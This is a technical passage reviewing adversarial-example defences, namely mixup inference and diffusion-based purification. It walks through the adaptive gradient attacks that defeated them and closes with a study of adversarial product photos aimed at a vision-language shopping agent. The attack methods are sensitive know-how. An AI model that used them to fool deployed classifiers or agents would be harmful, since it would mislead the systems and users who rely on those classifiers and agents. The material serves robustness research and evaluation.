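The table also shows a weakness in the condition for improved robustness, which can be met without correcting the label. In the fourth row, the truck score has risen from 0% to 5.6% and the cat score has fallen from 100% to 50%, so the condition is met, but the defence still predicts "cat".

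### What shrinkage achieves on its own

Perturbation shrinkage sounds helpful because halving the perturbation ought to halve the harm. But blending also halves the contribution of the original image. The calculation below does not come from Pang's paper. It isolates shrinkage by assuming that the network is exactly linear for every blend, including blends of adversarial examples:

F(λx + (1 − λ)s) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(s)

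Averaging over the random images gives

λF(x) + (1 − λ)F̄

where F̄ is the average prediction for the images in the collection that the defence draws from. The first term is the network's original, possibly wrong, prediction multiplied by λ. This multiplication shrinks every class score equally and cannot change which class is highest. The ratio of the perturbation's effect to the image's own contribution stays the same too, so shrinkage alone does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

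Only the second term can change the label, and it does not depend on the perturbation. The result depends on which images the defence draws:

- If they come equally from all classes, the second term adds the same amount to every score, and the label stays the same.
- If they all have the predicted label, the second term adds 1 − λ to the class that was already highest. The label stays the same, and the predicted class's score never falls, so the detector would flag nothing.
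- If they come equally from the other classes, the second term adds (1 − λ)/(L − 1) to every class except the predicted one.

The other-label variant therefore gives the predicted class a fixed handicap. If the predicted class led its nearest rival by m before blending, it now leads by

λm − (1 − λ)/(L − 1)

The label changes only if this is negative, which means

m < (1 − λ) / (λ(L − 1))

For ten classes and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.11. A prediction of 52% cat and 45% truck would change to truck, while one of 60% cat and 35% truck would not. With λ = 0.6 the limit is 0.07, and with 100 classes and λ = 0.5 it is 0.01. These limits are differences between probabilities because Pang and colleagues average the network's probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues describe the defence as averaging logits, which would change the scale.

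The handicap applies whether the prediction is right or wrong. It corrects some adversarial examples near the boundary, but it also makes the network misclassify ordinary images that it had classified correctly by a small margin. It would make the defence look effective against oblivious Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0, which have almost no margin, but it would rarely correct the higher-confidence examples that PGD usually finds for a network without adversarial training.

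The calculation doesn't refute Pang's theory, which treats G as non-linear, but it shows how much the defence depends on that non-linearity. In the truck example, the attack moved the difference between the cat and truck scores by 2, from −1 to +1. For the other-label variant to rank truck above cat, this shift has to fall below about 0.56, a loss of at least 72%. Shrinkage in a linear network removes only 50%. The rest must come from the network responding less than proportionally to the perturbation, either because the perturbation is smaller or because it now acts on a different image.

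Both are plausible for an oblivious attack, because the attacker searched for a perturbation that works on one image, and that perturbation may fail when half of the image is replaced by an image of a ship. Random resizing and padding can disrupt an oblivious attack similarly, although they need no mixup training.

### Results against an oblivious attack

Pang and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a ResNet-50 network. The main attack was oblivious and used untargeted PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200 attack steps.

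| Training | Inference | Accuracy under oblivious PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | ordinary | 3.1% |
| Mixup | other-label variant | 18.3% |
| Mixup | random cropping | 28.3% |
| Mixup | combined version | 30.7% |
| Mixup and adversarial training | ordinary | 42.5% |
| Mixup and adversarial training | other-label variant | 63.3% |

The other-label variant clearly disrupted the attack, raising the mixup network's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points. But random cropping, which Guo and colleagues had proposed as a defence, raised it by 25.2 points. Cropping does not use linear behaviour between distant images, so this result gives little support to the idea that exploiting such behaviour is an especially good way to remove a perturbation.

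The combined version did 2.4 points better than cropping. Pang's code tests the comparison defences on 1,000 images, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Detection probably contributed little to the combined version's lead over the other-label variant. When the network misclassifies an adversarial example, the detector can at best pass it on to the other-label variant. If it misses the example, the wrong label stays. Its only direct benefit under attack is to leave alone some of the 3.1% of images that the network still classifies correctly, which can explain at most about 3 of the 12.4 points. The rest probably comes from the lower λ, which is 0.4 in the combined version and 0.5 in the other-label variant alone. The detector makes the lower λ more practical because ordinary images avoid such heavy blending unless it flags them by mistake.

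A detector based on a fall in the predicted class's score works only if the network responds non-linearly to blended adversarial examples, because in the linear case the score never falls. Pang and colleagues found the fall reliable enough to detect oblivious PGD examples. An attacker who knew about this test could look for a perturbation that also keeps the score high in the blends.

The network with adversarial training gained more, 20.8 points. Before the defence, the attack had fooled it on 57.5% of images, and the gain equals 36% of these, compared with 16% for the network trained only with mixup. This is possibly because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so more of their wrong predictions have a small margin. If so, the handicap of 0.07 may account for some of the gain. It cannot explain much of the improvement that Pang and colleagues also report on CIFAR-100,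 where there are 100 classes and the handicap is close to zero.

The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 89.7% to 84.2% for the adversarially trained network. In a perfectly linear network, blending would affect only ordinary images with very small margins. The 5.5-point loss suggests that the network's predictions are often wrong for blends of clean images, although some of the loss may again come from the handicap. Classification also takes much more computation, since the network has to process 15 blends as well as the original image.

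### Tests without mixup training

Pang and colleagues also applied the other-label variant to two networks trained without mixup, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Both did worse under attack than the corresponding mixup-trained network with the same defence.

The difference probably does not come from the robustness of the undefended networks. In Lamb's experiments, 20 steps of PGD gave an error rate of 100% for an ordinary network and 99.27% for a mixup-trained one. The two adversarially trained networks had error rates of 54.87% and 54.89%. Mixup training therefore seems to make the blending step work better.

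This fits Pang's explanation, but there is a simpler one. A network trained without blended images will misclassify more of them, whether or not the input has been attacked. Mixup training corrects that without necessarily making the perturbation less effective, so the comparison supports using mixup training with this defence more than it supports the theory of why the defence works.

### The test with an adaptive attack

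Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that accounted for the blending. The example in their code uses ten steps of PGD and varies the number of samples the attacker averages from 1 to 30.

Tramèr and colleagues report that this attack left the adversarially trained network with roughly 57% accuracy when the defence used its other-label variant. That is about 6 points below the oblivious result and more than 14 points above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. The attack was not close to the worst case, because it averaged finished adversarial examples instead of averaging the gradient at every step. A later attack reduced the accuracy to 43.9%, so mixup inference did not provide the large improvement without additional training that the earlier result suggested.

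## A stronger attack on mixup inference

Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack left their best network with roughly 57% accuracy, not far below the 63.3% it kept when the attacker ignored the blending. Tramèr and colleagues saw this small difference as a warning sign. An attacker who knows about a defence can always run the oblivious attack too and keep the better result, so this knowledge should never make an attack weaker and usually makes it much stronger.

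A small difference could mean that the attack was weak, or that the defence works and knowing about it gives the attacker little to exploit. To find out which explanation applied, Tramèr and colleagues compared the paper's descriptions of the attack with its code.

### Averaging perturbations or gradients

Pang and colleagues describe the adaptive attack in two ways. In the main text, the attacker runs PGD several times on the same image and averages the finished adversarial examples. In the appendix, the attacker runs PGD once and averages the gradient over several blends at each step. The code uses the first method, although the second is more suitable.

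A made-up example with a single pixel shows why the difference matters. The attacker may raise or lower the pixel by up to ε, and the defence has two possible random draws. The slope of the loss with respect to the pixel's brightness is +3 in the first draw and −1 in the second.

If the attacker attacks each draw separately, he raises the pixel by ε for the first and lowers it by ε for the second. The two changes average to zero, which leaves the original image. If he averages the slopes first, he gets (3 − 1)/2 = +1 and raises the pixel by the full ε. The loss then rises by 3ε in the first draw and falls by ε in the second, so the mean loss rises by ε.

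Attacking each draw separately does not account for how steep its slope is, because each attack moves the pixel as far as the limit allows, whether the slope is 3 or 0.01. If a third draw also has slope −1, the slopes are 3, −1 and −1. Their average is +1/3, but the average of the three separate changes is −ε/3. Averaging the changes therefore lowers the mean loss by ε/9, whereas averaging the slopes before moving the pixel raises it by ε/3.

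More draws help only an attacker who averages gradients. The table reuses the pixel from the EOT example, whose slope is normally distributed over the draws with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. It shows how far the pixel moves in the right direction on average, as a share of ε, when the attacker picks the direction once and then moves the pixel as far as allowed.

| Draws | Averaging finished perturbations | Averaging gradients |
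|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 8% | 18% |
| 15 | 8% | 30% |
| 30 | 8% | 42% |

A single draw gives the right direction 54% of the time and the wrong one 46%, so on average the pixel moves the right way by 8% of the limit. Averaging 30 finished perturbations makes the result more consistent but leaves that 8% unchanged. The attacker is more likely to pick the right direction if he averages 30 gradients before moving the pixel. If the loss behaved like this, the larger sample numbers in Pang's code would do little for an attack that averages finished perturbations.

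In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the image changes. Separate attacks end at different images, and averaging those images gives one at which none of the attacks computed a gradient. An attack that averages gradients computes the gradient for every random draw at the current image, so it can correct its direction at the next step.

### Attacking the complete defence

The new attack treats the blending as part of the network. As Tramèr and colleagues write the defence, its output for an input x is

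ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σ z(x̃ₖ), summed over k = 1, …, K, with x̃ₖ = λx + (1 − λ)sₖ

Here z gives the network's logits, K is the number of blends and sₖ is the random image in blend k. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for the correct label y is

∇ₓ L(ẑ(x), y) = (λ/K) · Σ J(x̃ₖ)ᵀ · ∇L(ẑ, y)

The matrix J(x̃ₖ) describes how the logits for blend k respond to small changes in that blend, and the last term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged logits. Blending uses only multiplication and addition, so the attacker can compute every part of this formula exactly and doesn't need BPDA.

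The factor λ scales the gradient equally for every pixel, so it does not change the signs that PGD follows. The other-label variant excludes images with the label that the network predicts for x, and this selection has no useful gradient. An attacker can choose images by the same rule at each PGD step and treat them as fixed when calculating the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked Pang's strongest network, which combines mixup with adversarial training. They used Pang's released code on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and ran 50 steps of PGD with a step size of 1/255. Each step used as many blends as the defence does, with newly drawn images. They drew new images again to test the finished examples, so an example could not succeed just because it suited the images used to make it.

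| Attack on the network with adversarial training | Accuracy | Gain over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the network without mixup inference | 42.5% | — |
| Oblivious PGD | 63.3% | 20.8 points |
| Pang's adaptive attack | roughly 57% | about 14.5 points |
| New attack through the blending | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

Almost all of the apparent benefit disappeared. The remaining 1.4 points are too few to count as evidence of a benefit, because Pang and colleagues measured the 42.5% on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone. They had also attacked the undefended network with 200 steps, four times as many as the new attack used. The gain is therefore uncertain, while the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

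The result also bears on Pang's explanation of why blending should work. With λ = 0.6, blending shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255, yet the network does hardly better than against the full 8/255. One would expect this if scaling down the perturbation helps little when the original image is scaled down with it. Moving the perturbation to a different image didn't protect the network much either, because the attack found perturbations that still worked in blends it had not used.

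Part of the 13-point drop from Pang's adaptive attack may be due to the larger number of steps, since the example in Pang's code uses ten and the new attack used 50. Tramèr and colleagues did not report a test that changed only the averaging method, so how much each change contributed is unknown. They give mixup inference as an example of a simple rule, which is to attack the whole defence if it is differentiable from end to end. It is the only one of the thirteen defences they evaluated for which they list that rule alone.

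### Why the attack did not need separate EOT

Attacks on randomised defences usually average the gradient over many runs of the defence, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Tramèr and colleagues used only one run per step. Mixup inference already averages over 15 random blends to produce one answer, so the gradient of that answer is also an average over those 15 blends. With full EOT, ten runs per step would cover 150 blends.

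Drawing new images at each step adds further averaging, as Gao and colleagues found with other random defences. With the slopes in the earlier illustration, 15 draws give the correct direction 65% of the time. Over 50 steps of 1/255, the pixel would take about 15 more steps in the correct direction than in the wrong one. This is nearly twice the limit of 8/255, so the pixel would usually end up at or near the correct edge of its range.

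Averaging over more runs could still lower the accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues leave this to their readers as an exercise.

### How much lower the accuracy could be

The 43.9% is an upper bound from one modest attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought that more steps or repetitions would probably lower it, but did not try them because the blending makes each step computationally intensive. With 15 blends, 50 steps require 750 gradients per image. That is more computation than ordinary PGD needs but far less than the first EOT attacks on other random defences used, so a much more thorough test would be feasible.

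When repeating the attack, a tester should run each candidate through the defence many times, choose the one that succeeds most often, and then measure its success on new random draws. An example that fools a randomised defence once may have succeeded by chance, so counting the first success among many candidates would make the defence look weaker than it is.

A later test of attack strength also suggests that a better attack exists. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues modify a defended network so that it is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, they usually draw 999 random variations from inside the distortion limit and one at its edge. They then replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give the variation at the edge a different label.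 An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

Pang's original attack failed this test on mixup inference. The 2020 attack did better but also failed. These failures make it more likely that the true robust accuracy is below 43.9%, although they don't show by how much. Zimmermann and colleagues set the decision boundary very close to the planted example, and they warn that a test can be harder to pass than the real defence is to attack. The result is also not fully independent, because three of the four researchers who attacked mixup inference in 2020 helped to develop the test.

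A lower figure under a stronger attack might not show that mixup inference makes the network less robust, because the 42.5% for the undefended network is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it too.

### What the attack did not cover

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the other-label variant, on one network and one dataset. Pang and colleagues had recommended this variant to them in private correspondence. They did not attack the predicted-label variant, the combined version or the network trained with mixup alone, and they did not test the defence on CIFAR-100.

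The network with mixup alone would probably do much worse under the new attack. It had almost no robustness of its own, so most of its accuracy with the other-label variant came from disrupting an oblivious attack. The new attack removed most of that kind of gain from the stronger network.

The combined version is harder to judge because it uses the predicted-label variant as a detector. To defeat it, an attacker could make the network mislabel the image and keep the wrong class's score high in the blends, so that the detector accepts the wrong label. Alternatively, the attacker could let the detector flag the image and make the other-label variant choose a wrong class. The first attack may be easier because the detector's blends already favour the predicted class. Both sets of blends have exact gradients, so neither attack would require a new technique, but an experiment would have to show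 how well either works.

The two papers also differ on how many mixed images the defence uses per input. Pang and colleagues report 30, while Tramèr and colleagues give 15 for this variant. With 30 images, the defence's output would vary less from run to run, but an attacker who uses the same number would also get a more accurate gradient. Doubling the number is therefore unlikely to restore much robustness.

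Tramèr and colleagues report λ = 0.6 in all experiments, while Pang and colleagues vary λ with the network and the variant. The difference does not affect the main result, because Pang's code also sets λ to 0.6 for the network and variant under attack.

### The developers' response and later work

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message. Pang and colleagues were probably among those who agreed, since they had advised on which variant to test. The instructions for their code still cover only the original adaptive attack. As of May 2024, the code had last been changed in July 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

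The original accuracies have remained in use. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which proposes adding dummy classes to a classifier, compares its method with mixup inference using the accuracy that Pang and colleagues originally reported under ten steps of PGD. The new method still achieves higher accuracy, with a smaller network. The inflated figure for mixup inference does not favour the new method, but it does make mixup inference look like a stronger competitor than it is.

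*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists mixup inference among the defences applied when a model is in use. It recommends such defences as easy to deploy in self-driving cars and drones and as needing less computation than defences that change the training. Mixup inference saves computation only in training. A car using it would have to classify 15 or 30 blends for every camera image, and the best results also required an adversarially trained network.

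Few if any later defences seem to have developed the idea of blending inputs at inference, although this is hard to establish. Mixup inference is also one of the defences in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language-model agents receive a defence's paper and code and have to produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course.

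In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. In the 2025 conference version, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These are overall figures, not results for mixup inference, and the agents used models that are now at least a year old. Carlini and colleagues also found that giving agents the published paper describing an attack, where one existed, did not significantly improve their success. Those agents still had difficulty turning a known attack into working code for an unfamiliar defence.

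## Purifying images with diffusion models

Mixup inference disrupts a perturbation by blending the image with other pictures, but it does not repair the resulting damage to the image. Purification adds random noise to the image, then repairs it with a generative model trained on unaltered images, which removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to purify images with weaker generative models. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. They reported that their defence, DiffPure, beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

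### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that turns images into noise in many small steps. Step s shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise with a small variance βₛ. The result after t steps has a simple form, so the defence can jump straight to it:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x is the input and ε is a standard normal random number, drawn separately for each pixel value. The product ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ) falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows.

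The defence then removes the noise one step at a time:

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜz

The neural network ε̂ estimates the noise in xₜ. Each step subtracts a small part of this estimate, undoes the shrinking and adds a little fresh noise z with standard deviation σₜ. The final image goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining. DiffPure uses a continuous version of these steps, which works in much the same way.

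On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to step 100 of a 1,000-step process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule in which βₜ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the 1,000 steps. At step 100, ᾱₜ is about 0.90, so the defence multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 43 to the original 0–255 pixel values, while an attacker under the usual limit can change each value by at most 8.

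### How much noise to add

More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the model may then fill in details that belong to another class. Lee and Kim found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell steadily as they added noise, while accuracy under attack rose up to about step 200 and then fell. *ADBM* (2024) reports that, for one purifier at a perturbation limit of 8/255, going from step 100 to step 150 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.38% to 87.89% and raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%.

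Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems, neither of which guarantees that purification works. According to the first, adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but they may still be far apart at the noise level DiffPure uses. Although the noise is over five times as large as the perturbation in any one pixel, the perturbation adds up across the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 along that direction. The perturbation is therefore still about ten times as large as the noise in that direction, and the denoiser has to recognise and remove it.

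The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise level. This bound is smallest when the defence adds no noise, so it accounts for the harm noise does but not for its benefit.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Every part of DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can calculate its gradient exactly. But a hundred denoising steps, each with a network of tens of layers, form a chain of thousands of layers, in which the gradient can fade or explode. Ordinary software also stores every layer's intermediate values until it has calculated the gradient, which takes so much memory that Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. Because the noise changes on every run, the attacker also needs EOT.

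Developers of earlier purifiers had mostly avoided the problem by using BPDA and computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This works badly for diffusion models because the approximation leaves out how the purifier rewrites fine details. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.84% under an attack that used gradients of the purification process.

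Evaluating a purifier with BPDA can even hide a design mistake. GDMP, for example, steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with two measures of similarity. Under BPDA, all three versions had between 74% and 76% accuracy. With better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with one measure and 6.88% with the other. Steering presumably lowers accuracy because keeping the output close to an adversarial input also preserves part of the perturbation.

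### Adjoint, surrogate and checkpointed gradients

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation and saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient would be exact if the solver made no errors, but in practice the errors can be large enough to weaken the attack. Lee and Kim found a clear example in SODEF, a defence that also relies on a differential equation. Without SODEF, the classifier was 53.69% accurate under attack. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was only 49.28% when it used direct gradients, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

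Lee and Kim instead calculate gradients through a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker might replace 100 denoising steps with five and calculate the exact gradient of the shorter process. The attacker then tests the resulting example on the real defence. The gradient is slightly wrong for the full process, but calculating it involves fewer random draws and a much shorter chain of steps.

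Checkpointing gives the gradient of the full process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, apply it as follows:

1. Run the whole defence and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, run it again from its stored input and keep the network's intermediate values this time.
3. Calculate the gradient through that step and delete those values.
4. Repeat for the step before it until the gradient reaches the original input.

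With checkpointing, the attacker runs each step twice but keeps only one step's intermediate values in memory at a time. Kang and colleagues used it to run 1,000 steps on a graphics card that had too little memory for 30 without it.

Checkpointing does not stop the gradient from shrinking along the chain, so they also changed the loss:

L = L_class + λ · average over t of w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)

L_class is the usual classification loss, xₜ is the noisy image at step t as noise is added, x′ₜ is the partly denoised image at the same step as noise is removed, d is the distance between the two images, and λ and w(t) are weights. Raising the second term makes the denoiser reconstruct the image badly. This term gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps as well as at the end of the chain.

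### DiffPure under better attacks

The table shows how the measured robust accuracy of DiffPure changed. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50. All perturbation limits are L-infinity. The adjoint rows give DiffPure's original claims.

| Dataset and limit | Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 100 | 20 | 70.64% |
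| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 100 | 20 | 46.88% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 100 | 20 | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 20 | 20 | 38.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 100 | 20 | 28.13% |

DiffPure's measured robustness depended on the attack as well as the gradient. With surrogate gradients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under plain PGD with averaging. In Kang's tests, its accuracy stayed above 82% under black-box attacks, which use no gradients.

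The two CIFAR-10 re-measurements agree closely, but both are upper bounds measured on a sample of 512 images, so 47% is not necessarily the true value. *ADBM* calls the surrogate attack insufficient because it does not compute the full gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which presents the SSNI purifier, nevertheless uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments and cites Lee and Kim in support. Lee and Kim found surrogate gradients better than adjoint ones but recommend the full gradient whenever memory allows.

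The re-measurements also suggest that randomness matters less than it first appeared. Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy with random denoising and 39.86% with a deterministic version, and concluded that fresh noise in the reverse steps was important. In Lee and Kim's tests, random denoising beat a usually deterministic method by only about 8 points at step 100 and was about a point behind at step 200. Much of the original 31-point gap may therefore have come from noise making the attack's gradients worse.

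### Comparison with adversarial training

In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network of the same size had 66.01% accuracy under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure's 47%. The current RobustBench leader has 75.28% robust accuracy. DiffPure classifies about 90% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy under attack is about what Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017.

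Lee and Kim improved purification by running it eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later, and averaging ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82%, still below that of adversarial training. On ImageNet, their version's robust accuracy was 42.15%, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but they used only 20 attack steps. DiffAttack, with 100 steps, later reduced the original DiffPure's accuracy from about 39% to 28.13%, so the apparent lead on ImageNet may not hold under a longer attack.

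Combining purification with adversarial training does not help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that purifying images before an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness, but Lee and Kim used better gradients and found that it reduced robustness. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with noise up to step 100 and 52.97% with noise up to step 200. The classifier had learned to handle small perturbations of real images, not the changes that the purifier makes.

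DiffPure's remaining advantage may be that it does not depend on a particular kind of attack. A network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them but only 4.8% against attacks that slightly warp the image. Nie and colleagues reported 70.0% and 55.0% for DiffPure against the same two kinds of attack. Both DiffPure figures are probably too high because the attacks used adjoint gradients, but its accuracy against warping could be much lower than 55.0% and still exceed 4.8%.

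### Repeated attempts and larger, smoother changes

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over random purifications can mislead an attack. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is +1 in two purifications and −3 in a third. The average is −1/3, so the attacker lowers the pixel. But if raising it would fool the defence in the first two cases, an attacker who ignored the third would succeed two times out of three. DiffHammer therefore concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Wang and colleagues also object to scoring each example on a single random purification, because a real attacker can submit the same image again.

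In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) likewise attribute DiffPure's reputation to inaccurate gradients and single-draw tests. They argue that an attack mainly steers the diffusion model rather than the classifier. The purifier is also a neural network, and an adversarial input can make it produce an image from the wrong class. According to the paper, the defence "collapses" once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submission.

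DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with a measure of perceptual similarity. These changes resemble natural variations in light and colour, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a variant of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps and 20 draws on 64 images. This result cannot be compared with the 47% in the table, because the changes do not have to stay within 8/255.

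*TARO* responds with a new purifier and reports that it remained substantially more robust under the same attack. Its developers ran this test themselves on 64 images, using an attack designed against older purifiers, so the claim still needs testing against an attack built for the new defence.

### A version with a proof

A diffusion model can also denoise images inside randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies and guarantees that the result stays the same for any perturbation within a certain radius. Denoising each copy before classifying it produces a larger majority, which enlarges the guaranteed radius. For each copy, the defence finds the diffusion step t with the same ratio of noise to image, and multiplies the copy by √ᾱₜ so that it resembles the model's usual input at that step. It then removes the estimated noise in a single step and classifies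 the result.

If σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, with pixel values on the model's scale, the match requires σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ. The denoised image is then

x̂ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together replace the original classifier. Using one denoising step keeps the amount of computation manageable, since 100 steps for each of 100,000 copies would require ten million runs of the diffusion network for a single image.

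DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise, as randomized smoothing does, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs would also have a robustness guarantee. At σ = 0.17 and with 90% of the votes, the guaranteed L2 radius is about 0.22, far below the L2 distortion of 1.74 that an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can reach. Even at σ = 0.5, which corresponds to about diffusion step 260, more than 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to receive the same label for the radius to reach 1.74. The guarantee is consistent with the successful attacks on DiffPure and does not support its originally reported robust accuracy of 70.64%.

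### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

All these tests used image classifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests purifiers in front of a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The agent sees a web page with five product cards and has to choose the requested product. The attacker controls the photo on one wrong card and can change each pixel value by up to 64/255. The changes are visible, but people identified the products at least as accurately as in the original photos.

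Most diffusion purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. On a set of 250 questions about text in photographs, resizing lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points without any attack (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0). The study therefore cuts the page into overlapping tiles and purifies each at full resolution. This reduced the loss to 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6), but only when the agent took a vote over 20 purified copies.

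The study compares these purifiers:

- Fixed noise adds the same amount everywhere, up to 20% of the diffusion process.
- Divide-and-Conquer goes up to 40% in the regions that activate the model most and 20% elsewhere. A stronger version uses 30% elsewhere.
- SSNI estimates a suitable noise level from the input.
- DiffCAP chooses its noise level with a stopping rule based on image features.

The first attacker, which the study calls "grey-box", knows the agent's model but not the defence, so its attack is oblivious in the sense used here. The study scores each defence on the worst of eight perturbations per page, three of them optimised to survive compression and rescaling. The adaptive attacker starts from the oblivious attack's result and runs 60 more steps through the defence, averaging over two noise draws at each step when the defence is random. Gradients through the diffusion purifiers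 are exact and computed with checkpointing. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product, with 95% intervals. "Clean cost" is the loss of accuracy on 200 unattacked pages.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Pages attacked | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
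| Fixed noise | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

Divide-and-Conquer was far better than JPEG or plain noise against the oblivious attacker. On 273 further pages, Divide-and-Conquer kept 83.2%, while the best simple transformation with a similar drop in clean performance kept 44.0%. The gap was similar with a second vision-language model.

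Its special treatment of important regions contributed little. Without it, accuracy under the oblivious attack was 84.2%, and the difference of 3.3 points could be due to chance (−1.7 to 9.2). Estimating the noise level from the input, as SSNI does, was worse than using a fixed level. Across all 60 pages, accuracy was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the attacker used smooth perturbations, presumably because they look like ordinary image content.

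The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by 30 points for Divide-and-Conquer and 34 for fixed noise, similar to the drops for JPEG and plain noise. The diffusion purifiers still did much better because they started higher. But the attack calculated only 120 gradients for each perturbation, compared with 4,000 in Lee and Kim's attack on CIFAR-10, so a longer attack could reduce the remaining accuracy considerably.

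The study's own checks also suggest that its attack was not close to the worst case. On 20 pages, tripling the number of steps and adding a restart lowered the score for fixed noise from 95.0% to 80.0% and for Divide-and-Conquer from 97.5% to 95.0%. The starting scores are far above the 50.8% and 57.5% for all 60 pages, so this check seems to cover unusually difficult pages or only part of the attack. On ten pages, the study also raised the limit to 128/255, half the full brightness range. The two purifiers still scored 35% and 30%, even though an attacker with that much freedom could make the photo look quite different.

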